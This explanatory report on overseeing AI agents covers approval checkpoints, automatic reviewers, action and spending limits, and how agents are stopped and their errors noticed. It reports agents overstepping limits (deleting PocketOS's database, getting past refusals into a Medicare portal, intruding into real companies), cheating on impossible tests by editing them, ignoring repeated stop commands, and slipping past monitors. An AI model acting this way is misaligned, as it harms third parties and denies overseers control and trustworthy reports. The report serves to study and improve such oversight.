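Designers also choose how widely a person's answer applies. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a Codex user overrules the automatic reviewer, her approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still reject it. Narrow approvals are sensible because they limit what a hasty "yes" can do. Refusals should be broad for the same reason. For example, "do not contact the library again" rules out the library's contact form, which "do not send this email" would still allow. A broad refusal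 is most reliable if the harness enforces it through permissions, for instance by blocking the library's addresses for the rest of the task.

### Consent on other people's behalf

The woman cannot consent on the librarian's behalf to spending a morning on her emails, or on the other reader's behalf to giving up the room. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the agent, its user or the request.

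Asking a person for approval does not protect others when that person wants the harmful action. Clearer requests and more attentive approvers do not help in such cases, because they only make the agent follow its operator's wishes more faithfully. A checkpoint might have saved the stranger's place in the queue, since most people would refuse to let an agent remove someone as an experiment, but a user who wanted the place herself could have said yes. If somebody did order the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, that person would have approved it immediately.

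Developers also mostly measure success from the user's side. When Anthropic graded real sessions for serious harm, it counted harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves some risky actions because the user asked for them. This is reasonable when the user's own files are at risk, but much less so when a volunteer's reputation is.

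Supporters of approval can answer that most operators are considerate, and that a recorded approval at least identifies someone who can be held responsible. Some developers also build in a little protection for outsiders. Anthropic's reviewer has rules against changing shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name. The reviewer would block that, partly because the job might belong to someone else.

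Third parties can also require their own approval before an agent's action takes effect. The maintainers of matplotlib decide which code enters the project, and a library can hold public comments until the librarian has read them. Only this arrangement lets the people affected decide, but it also makes them check agent contributions they never wanted.

### Automatic reviewers

Developers have begun to hand most approvals to a second AI model. This automatic reviewer compares the agent's proposed action with the user's instructions and a list of dangerous kinds of action, then allows or blocks it. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. The company had begun making it the default in Claude Code in August.

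In Claude Code, ordinary software first lets through actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files or editing them within the project. The rest go to the reviewer, which runs a fast check to flag anything doubtful. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, then re-examines the flagged actions. This second check matters because Anthropic found that the fast check alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions.

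OpenAI's version examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where Codex can work freely. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. The reviewer reduced the number of questions that reached a person to three.

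The reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action or missing a dangerous one. No developer has said what share of real actions is dangerous, so the table converts the published rates into separate counts per 1,000 harmless actions and per 1,000 dangerous actions.

| Who reviewed, and what | Wrongly blocked per 1,000 harmless actions | Missed per 1,000 dangerous actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's first version: 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and 52 real cases of agents overstepping | 4 | 170 |
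| Anthropic's first version: 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | not tested | 57 |
| Anthropic's version of August 2026: the commands from the tester study | not published | 110 |
| OpenAI's version of April 2026: requests that users had approved, and invented cases of agents overstepping | 9 | 97 |
| The 1,053 human testers | not published | 864 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. OpenAI's figure of 9 is also a share of only the requests that reached its reviewer. As a share of everything the agent did, it is less than 1 in 1,000.

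If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, Anthropic's first version would miss about 2 of them and block 4 harmless ones. People as inattentive as the testers would miss 9. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which may be closer to ordinary use, about four of every five actions the first version blocked would be harmless. That is tolerable as long as the agent can usually find another way to continue.

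The figure of 170 per 1,000 comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 300 per 1,000. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

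There is a strong case for the automatic reviewer on plainly dangerous commands. In the tester study it blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers refused only six that it let through, so adding a human check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The case is weaker for ambiguous actions. An independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios found that Claude Code's reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. That rate is a poor guide to everyday work, where most actions are not ambiguous. But in ambiguous cases the operator has an advantage over any reviewer, since only she knows whether "sort out Thursday" meant that the agent could cancel.

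Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The difference may not be due to the reviewer, because users mostly chose which type of approval to use, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as a guarantee of security.

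All these error rates come from coding and running software systems, where a reviewer can look for deletions and leaked data. In the Claude apps now adopting automatic review, agents may also correspond with strangers. A reviewer looking only for deletions and leaks could miss that a polite email to the library, sent at the user's request, is the sixth of the day.

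## Limits on number, speed, cost and irreversible effects

If an agent were limited to five emails a day, a simple counter in the harness would stop the sixth, regardless of its content. Action limits like this are predictable and easy to enforce, because the harness, a payment company or the host can apply them without judging whether a particular action is wise. For the same reason, they are as crude as permissions and can block a wise action or allow an unwise one.

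### Four limits and what each leaves alone

A cap on attempts ends the run after a set number of tries. A rate limit sets how many actions the agent may take in an hour or a day, and a spending cap sets how much money it may commit, per purchase or in total. A bar on irreversible acts blocks any action that nobody can undo. A softer version delays such an action so that someone can cancel it.

| Limit | Example for the library errand | Harm it bounds | Harm it leaves alone |
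|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on attempts | Three tries at moving the booking | Long runs in which the agent keeps looking for another way | Anything the agent does on its first try |
| Rate limit | Two emails a day | Floods of messages, and damage that builds up before anyone notices | A slow nuisance that never ends |
| Spending cap | $10 per purchase and $20 in total | The operator's bill | Harm that costs no money |
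| Bar or delay on irreversible acts | Every email waits an hour before it goes out | Losses that someone spots in time | Harm that nobody spots during the delay |

An agent can publish a defamatory post in a single action, so caps on attempts, rate limits and spending caps may not prevent it. The post about Scott Shambaugh would have passed all three because the agent published it once and for free. A ban on publishing would have stopped the post, but it would also have blocked every harmless post on the same blog. A delay would have helped only if someone had read the post before it went live and objected.

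Rate limits are most useful against errors that repeat. The damage is roughly the harm per action, times the number of actions per hour, times the hours until someone notices. If an agent sends 100 wrong notices an hour and nobody looks for eight hours, 800 people receive one. A limit of two an hour would reduce that to 16. But a limit of two emails a day still allows 730 a year, so an operator who wants to protect a single recipient, such as a librarian, also needs to cap the total. And forty operators who each keep to two emails a day can still send her eighty a day, because none of them can see the others' messages.

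### How risk builds up over repeated attempts

How many attempts should an operator allow? The model that Bouke built alongside his audit of incidents gives a way to calculate it. He calls it a competing-hazards model. A hazard is the chance that something happens at a given attempt if the run is still going, and the hazards compete because a run can end in only one way. At each attempt, there are four possible endings:

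- The agent finishes the task within its scope, with chance *s*.
- The agent stops safely, with chance *g*.
- A monitor halts the run, with chance *d*.
- The agent escapes its scope, meaning that an out-of-scope action takes effect, with chance *e*.

Adding these gives *h*, the chance that the run ends at that attempt. Otherwise, with chance 1 − *h*, the agent tries again. To escape on its third attempt, for example, a run must continue twice and then escape, which has a chance of (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*) × *e*. If the rates stay constant, adding up the chances for every attempt from the first to the *K*th gives:

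chance of escape within *K* attempts = (*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*)

The first factor is the share of endings that are escapes, and the second is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt *K*. The risk cannot exceed the first factor, however many attempts the operator allows.

As an invented example, suppose *e* is 0.01, *s* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.04, and there is no monitor, so *d* is 0. Then *h* is 0.10, so one ending in ten is an escape. An operator who accepts a 5% risk can allow at most six attempts. The table also gives the results for an agent that stops safely more often, with *g* at 0.14.

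| Attempts allowed | Escapes (*g* = 0.04) | Finishes the task (*g* = 0.04) | Escapes (*g* = 0.14) | Finishes the task (*g* = 0.14) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 5.2% | 26.1% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 43.9% | 4.9% | 24.7% |
| No cap | 10.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |

With the higher *g*, the risk stays below 5% at any number of attempts, so the operator no longer needs a cap to meet her tolerance.

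Under constant rates, a cap and more frequent stopping both reduce finished tasks in the same proportion as escapes, because the ratio of finished tasks to escapes depends only on *s* and *e*. That ratio is five to one throughout the table. Using permissions to block out-of-scope actions works better. If this halves *e*, the risk of an escape over six attempts falls from 4.7% to 2.4%, while the chance of finishing rises slightly, to 23.7%.

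A cap looks better when the task is impossible, because *s* is then 0 and the cap cannot prevent the agent from finishing. With the other numbers unchanged, an agent without a cap escapes in 20% of runs, and a cap of six attempts reduces that to 5.3%. If an agent without a cap never stops on its own and nobody halts it, it is certain to escape eventually. Operators seldom know beforehand which tasks are impossible, but possible ones tend to finish early, so impossible tasks make up a growing share of the runs that continue. It therefore makes sense to set the cap high enough for most successful runs to finish, but not much higher.

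The risk is much higher for a company that runs many agents. If a hundred independent agents each have a 4.7% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100, or about 99%. Limiting each agent to a single attempt lowers this only to 63%. A cap that seems strict for one agent can therefore do little to limit the risk from a fleet, which needs a much lower *e*.

That figure holds only if the agents act independently, and they may not. If all hundred get the same broken task and either all escape or none do, the chance of any escape is only 4.7%, but any escape would involve all hundred at once. Agents can also affect one another. In all seven multi-agent incidents in Bouke's audit, the agents had improvised a shared channel that nobody meant to give them.

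The formula also assumes that the rates don't change during a run. But an agent may become more likely to look outside its scope after several failures, or may learn from a block. If it knows how many attempts it has left, its behaviour may depend on that number, and rates measured with a limit of twenty would then poorly predict its behaviour with a limit of six. The formula counts only whether an escape happens, so a stray email and a deleted database count the same.

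No published evaluation in the audit supplies all the inputs needed to set a cap this way. A tester would have to record how each run ended and at which attempt, and count safe stops, failures and runs that used up their attempts separately. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined, 79 do not distinguish runs that used up their attempts from the other outcomes, and 90 do not state whether the agent knew its limit. They also use 17 units for an attempt, from one tool call to a minute of running time, and a 1% risk per tool call is very different from a 1% risk per minute. The most complete evaluation is a study with 840 runs, which recorded blocked and successful actions but did not count safe stops. For now, a company that wants to set a cap this way has to estimate the rates from its own logs.

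### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command deleted the database and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

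Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and it deleted the database as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The command also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway later recovered all the data.

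A token with narrower permissions would have helped, as with Kiro, but of the action limits, only a ban or delay on irreversible actions suits this case. The agent needed only one attempt, so a cap on attempts would not have helped, and neither would a rate limit or a spending cap.

Railway already had such a delay. When a customer deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database) through the company's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Deletions through the programming interface, which software uses, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The delay therefore applied to people, who usually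 know why they are deleting something, but not to scripts and agents.

On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That is probably right for this exact command, but the delay does not help if an agent writes wrong entries into a database without deleting it.

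The case also shows why a rule against irreversible acts is hard to write. Deleting a volume was reversible by one route and irreversible by another, so a harness with a list of irreversible acts would have had to detect which route the agent was taking. Kaul and colleagues count it as a governance failure when an agent chooses an irreversible act when an equivalent reversible one is available. A harness could apply that idea by sending every deletion through the route with the delay, but only if the host offers and documents one.

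### Delayed sending and undo

A host or harness can make an action reversible by delaying it, or by carrying it out and keeping what is needed to restore the earlier state. Railway, for example, removes a volume from view but keeps the data. An email can only be delayed, because nobody can undo the recipient's reading of it.

Delayed sending is simple to build. When the model tries to send an email, the harness places it in an outbox and notifies the model that it hasn't gone out yet. The user can read, change or cancel the email, and if they do nothing for an hour, the harness sends it. Many email services already offer a delay of a few seconds, which is long enough to notice a missing attachment but too short for someone who isn't watching their agent.

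Unlike an approval checkpoint, a delay lets the email go out if nobody responds. It therefore demands less attention and causes less approval fatigue, but it protects nobody if the operator never opens the outbox. A delay suits actions that are usually harmless and that somebody is likely to check. A message that accuses a named person of something should require explicit approval.

The right length depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, because its customers' systems stopped working. If an agent had deleted an archive the company opens once a month, 48 hours would probably have been too short.

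Delaying deletion can also block new work. In a forum thread called *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user reported that they could not reinstall a deleted service because the old volume still counted towards their storage allowance during its 48-hour grace period. Hosts can avoid this by not counting data that is due for deletion, but they then pay to store it.

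These measures protect third parties only if actions that affect them can also be undone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can stop or undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, not just on the model. For example, the gym where an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list could have made the removal reversible by keeping removed entries for a day.

No one seems to have published measurements of how much harm delayed sending or undo prevents when agents act. Railway has not reported how many deletions its customers have reversed since May. A count of cancelled emails would not be enough on its own to show how much harm was prevented, because people also cancel emails for reasons of style.

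### The vending machine that gave away its stock

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claudius, a Claude-based agent, run small shops in Anthropic's offices. In November they offered a shop to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom so reporters could test how Claudius coped with difficult customers. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and handled requests by chat. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

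Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished, describes how nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius. One sent more than 140 messages to talk it into a day of free goods, and another got it to cut every price to zero by making a false claim about a company rule. Claudius also acquired a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away, although the newsroom later returned it. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A newer model, supervised by an AI "chief executive", held out for a while before the reporters got everything free again.

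The $80 cap limited the size of each purchase, but not the number of purchases or what Claudius did with the stock. Twelve purchases of $80 would have used nearly all its money. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so a person presumably approved that order, which would mean two guardrails failed to prevent it.

The shop's software could have limited the loss from giveaways by refusing any price below what Claudius had paid, or by capping the total value of giveaways at, say, $20 a day, or $420 over the three weeks. Customers could not have talked the software out of either limit, because it would not have been part of the conversation. A cap on messages per customer would have been less effective, because it would have cut short the 140-message campaign but not stopped the false claim about company rules.

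A cap on giveaways has to cover every way of giving something away. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half after the company added an AI chief executive to its shops, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also reduced revenue. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. These results are a good reason to cap the total loss, though they don't come from a test of a fixed limit. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the agent running the shops, and had similar weaknesses. Anthropic was also changing the tools and instructions at the time.

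### Spending mandates

A spending cap is most reliable when the payment system enforces it, because any payment over the cap then fails no matter what the agent does. Several payment schemes for agents now work this way. In most of them, the buyer signs a mandate, which is a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what terms, and other parties check each purchase against it.

Google announced one of the most detailed, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and the industry body FIDO Alliance is now turning it into a standard. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000 in total. She will not be there to approve the purchase, so it goes as follows:

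1. The agent sets out what it thinks she wants. She confirms it on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs two "open" mandates, one with conditions on what the agent may buy and one with a budget and the permitted means of payment.
2. When the agent finds tickets, the seller returns a signed statement of the final order. The agent uses its own digital key to sign "closed" mandates for that order alone.
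3. The seller checks the order against her conditions, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment against her budget. If either check fails, the purchase does not go through.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks, even when a seller uses an AI agent to deal with customers. It recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that one approval cannot lead to several purchases.

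Such a scheme would have stopped Operator from buying eggs, because Geoffrey Fowler would not have signed a mandate to buy them. Even with a mandate for $20, the payment would have failed, because the budget applies to the total, including the tip and fees.

Mandates also have weaknesses. The agent drafts the mandate, so a misunderstanding can end up in the text that the user signs. She has to spot it, and her attention is as limited here as at any other approval checkpoint. A budget caps the price but doesn't ensure good value, so $990 for two bad seats would pass unless she had added a condition about the seats. The shopping agent is responsible for not using an approval twice, even though the specification treats it as a potential attacker. It would be safer if the company that holds the card details also counted how many times each approval was used.

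Mastercard introduced a similar product for businesses, Agent Pay for Machines, in June 2026. A business gives its agent a credential, lists the permitted purchases and sets spending limits, and the scheme enforces them when the agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits a business had set. In a separate trial of Mastercard's consumer scheme, an agent bought a cup of coffee.

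Card companies do not yet routinely share the information needed for such checks. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical standards body for card payments, is developing a way for sellers, banks and card networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a shared framework for recognising trusted agents in September, but Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* notes that they had given no timetable or technical specification.

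Neither AP2's documentation nor the report on Mastercard's pilot gives figures for how many wrong purchases the limits prevented, and there seem to be no independent measurements. The pilots show that an agent can complete a purchase within its limits. To measure how well the limits work, a tester would have to give agents the same shopping tasks with and without mandates, including some on which they are likely to overspend or buy the wrong thing. The tester would also have to count the bad purchases that went through and the good ones that the mandates blocked.

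## Stopping an agent, and noticing that it must be stopped

"Stopping an agent" can mean that the agent ends its own work, a person interrupts it, or an operator or host cuts off its access. An action limit ends a run after a preset number of actions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Other stops require a person or the agent to recognise that the run should end.

Suppose the woman's agent reads on the library's website that readers can't move a booking less than two days ahead. The agent can stop itself by reporting this to her. To do so, the model has to recognise that no permitted step remains and choose to leave the task unfinished, and the harness has to let the run end. Bouke counts a safe stop only if the harness ends the run, because a harness may give another turn to an agent that tries to stop.

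The woman can interrupt the agent if she notices a problem while she can still prevent harm. She also needs a control that she can reach quickly and that works even if the model doesn't follow her instructions.

To cut off access, someone has to know which accounts and tokens the agent is using and have the power to cancel them. The woman can withdraw the agent's access to her email, and the library can suspend her card, even if the agent doesn't respond to a command to stop.

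### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to research how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI wanted it to answer such questions from published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

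The agent had trouble finding the figure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, for statistics on the national health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent gained access to non-public parts of the portal.

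Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. OpenAI describes the obstacle more mildly, as difficulty obtaining the information, but agrees that the agent then took unauthorised actions. The company says the agent was still looking for the original figure when it examined the portal's technical files. On either account, the agent could have stopped and reported that it couldn't find the figure in public sources.

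According to Live Science, the portal holds aggregate statistics, and separate systems hold individual claims and payments. OpenAI says the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, but it did not access individual patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's accounts conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also said there was no such evidence. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

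OpenAI's agents had also used three other Australian government sites. Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But OpenAI later said that a crime statistics site had returned operational logs, and that it was unclear how much of what the agents retrieved from a Victorian health agency should have been accessible.

Why the agent carried on is harder to establish. A refusal from a website can mean the page is broken, the request contained a mistake, or the visitor has no right to the information. Trying again is sensible in the first two cases, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be little use. Training may also matter, because if developers reward a model only for finding the answer, it will get no reward for truthfully reporting that the answer isn't public.

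Most of OpenAI's remedies limit what an agent can do if it fails to stop, rather than making it better at stopping. The company blocked live internet access in these research environments, so agents now read stored copies of web pages, and it expanded its monitoring. Anthropic also said it was changing its training after its own incidents (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*). OpenAI has since treated the problem as a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its head of safety systems told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

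### Gemini's three stops

Google says its Gemini model stopped in all three of its May intrusions once it recognised that the targets were real, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it realised it was accessing real companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

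Gemini stopped too late to prevent the intrusions, and only because it noticed that it was no longer in a test. Noticing this would not have helped in Australia, where the agent's task was to do research on real websites. The Medicare agent needed to recognise that it lacked authorisation, and a model that stops whenever it discovers a real company might still carry on when a real website refuses it access.

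Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini stops reliably. A model that stopped in only 37% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of stopping all three times.

Google said it did not need to announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. That fairly describes how the model behaved after it got in. But the three companies needed to know about the intrusions whether or not the agent had stopped, so that they could check their systems and close the way in.

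### Giving an agent a way out

The best-known evidence that agents stop more often when they have an acceptable way to do so comes from programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automated tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, one test might require a calculation to return 4 while another requires the same calculation to return 5. The agents were told to follow the description, so they could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

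The fall in cheating from 54% to 9%, mentioned earlier, was for OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of 349 such tasks. It came after the researchers let the agent flag a task for a human, which ended the run immediately. The same option cut the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on about half of the tasks without it.

Even without the flag, the agents had strict instructions, adapted from a version that told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the harness required a fixed number of turns and returned feedback after each failed submission, so an agent could say that the task was impossible and still be prompted to try again. With the flag, an agent could make the harness stop. The researchers also told the agents when to use the flag, and this extra instruction may account for some of the improvement.

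Across all the models, allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed attempts, raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues recommend offering the flag because it reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly.

These models date from 2025, and their cheating affected only code in a test environment, so there is little reason to expect the same reduction in an agent that writes to librarians. Still, impossible tasks seem to be a risk outside programming tests. From developers' figures, Bouke calculates that agents coordinated outside their scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Part of the difference may be because unsolved tasks tend to run longer, which gives agents more opportunities to coordinate.

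### Measuring whether agents stop

A benchmark that records only finished tasks can hide a large difference in behaviour. Suppose two agents each finish 70 of 100 tasks, so both score 70%. The first reports that it cannot do the remaining 30, while the second breaks a rule in 10 of them and runs out of attempts in 20.

Several recent benchmarks measure abstention, which means recognising that a task should not go ahead and declining to continue. Bouke describes four approaches:

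- One set of tasks covers searching, shopping and work on a command line, and labels each abstention as timely, delayed or failed.
- AgentAbstain pairs tasks on which an agent should act with similar ones on which it should not, so an agent can't do well by always stopping.
- FeasiGen removes a tool that the task requires and measures how often the agent continues anyway.
- HopRefusalBench tests whether agents halt during searches with several linked steps, and counts runs that exhausted their budget separately from runs in which the agent chose to stop.

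These benchmarks measure an agent's decision to stop, but not what happens to other people when it carries on. An agent that repeats a useless search and one that breaks into a website have both failed to abstain, but the first wastes its operator's money while the second harms a stranger.

Most other evaluations have the opposite gap. Of the 102 in Bouke's audit, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Developers can't use the other 82 to tell whether a new model breaks fewer limits because it stops more often or only because it finishes more tasks.

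### Telling an agent to stop

An agent running on the OpenClaw framework was deleting a user's Gmail messages. The user noticed while it was happening and repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting them.

A command typed into a chat is a weak way to stop an agent because it reaches the model as another written instruction, which works only if the model follows it. The harness may also hold the command until the current step ends. If that step deletes a thousand emails, they are gone before the model receives the command. On a long task, a summary of the conversation may later omit it.

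A reply that the agent has stopped is not proof either, as the case at the university laboratory shows.

A stop button in the harness is stronger, because the harness can block any further requests from the model. But it can't stop a command that another computer is already executing. Revoking access is stronger still. Once Gmail no longer accepts the agent's token, it rejects any further deletions, even if the stop button is faulty or a second copy of the agent is running.

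Revocation has to be quick to be useful. If an agent deletes five messages a second, a user who needs two minutes to find the right settings page loses 600. Revocation also has to cover every token the agent holds. The security executive writing in TechRadar argues that ending an agent's process is not enough if its tokens remain valid, and that someone should also check for what the agent left behind, such as newly connected apps or notes for other agents. The woman's agent, for example, might have scheduled an email to the library for the next morning, and stopping the agent would not cancel it.

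No single party can always revoke all of an agent's access. According to the same article, the US agencies' guidance is that AI developers should revoke the credentials they control. If an agent has gained access to someone else's system, the owner of that system has to learn that the agent was there and then revoke its access.

How much a person can do also depends on how much the agent completes before a person is next involved. Wang and colleagues compare three cases. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, he could close the window. When Replit's agent deleted a founder's database, the founder learned of it only afterwards. The customers affected by the Kiro outage had never dealt with the agent. The researchers write that practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and hearing nothing until the end, and they call for controls between the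 two. An operator could, for example, have an agent pause after every ten deletions and show what it has deleted.

### Noticing in time

Someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to press a stop button. OpenAI took a week to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Business Today. A company that runs many agents at once can't realistically watch them all constantly. The lawyer Everett Lupton told Live Science that no one can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions in a short time, and he recommends systems that automatically stop such an agent when something unusual happens.

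In Bouke's model, monitoring reduces the chance of an out-of-scope effect only if it ends the run, so raising an alarm is not enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. That would be much better than a delay of weeks, but it would have protected the portal only if someone had stopped the agent before it got in.

Automatic monitors also miss things. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the records of agents that had cheated on impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems but only 42–65% on larger projects with many files. In some of the missed cases, the monitor had accepted a plausible reason the agent gave for its change, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

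Three incidents show how long it can take to discover a problem and give notice of it when nobody detects it at the time. The Medicare dates come from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament, as reported by Information Age. The Philadelphia dates come from the police statement in The Pulse of NH. For Gemini, the table uses the date when Irregular, the company that ran the test, says it told the AI developers.

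| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Gemini's entry into three companies | May | Late July | No date given | About 7–13 weeks | Unknown |

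The Medicare total is 83 days using Australian dates, or 84 counting from the US date of the breach. The four months often given for Gemini end when Google publicly confirmed the incident, so the three companies may have known earlier. Because these are cases that became public, they can't show how long discovery usually takes.

The Medicare breach was slow to be discovered partly because nobody was looking for it. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed "billions" of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

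The delay between discovery and notice is easier to criticise, because by then the developer knew whom its agent had affected. A company may need a few days to establish what happened, but it can send a short warning first and the details later. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took at least 29 to tell Services Australia. During those 29 days, anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have exploited it.

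A warning can also be delayed. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. This also cut off access, but it came 88 days after the breach and shut out the portal's ordinary users. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until 19 September.

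Telling those affected is also separate from telling the public. In late July, Irregular told four developers that their models had reached real systems through the same fault in its tests. The developers disclosed this separately, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

### Logs kept by the affected party

A developer's records show what its agent requested and what came back, but they may not show what happened next inside another organisation. Anderson reports that after Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police, the police found the tip in their website's records. Only the police could establish that no detective had acted on it.

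The affected party can also use its own logs to check the developer's account. Services Australia checked its records to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI's changing account of the credentials shows that such a check is worthwhile even if the developer is honest. Loris Degioanni of Sysdig told Live Science that oversight should rely on records that nobody can alter rather than on what the agent reports about itself. A log on the receiving system meets that standard best if the agent can't reach it.

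Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. Services Australia found OpenAI's email 84 days after the breach, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip after 81 days. With that retention period, they would have had six and nine days left, respectively, to save the evidence. A host can reduce the risk of losing evidence by keeping logs for a year, but it then has to store and protect more information about its ordinary visitors.

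Even a complete log may not show that an agent was involved. To find out which of her emails were written by software, the librarian would have to match her records with those of the operators or developers, and she can't ask them unless she knows who they are.

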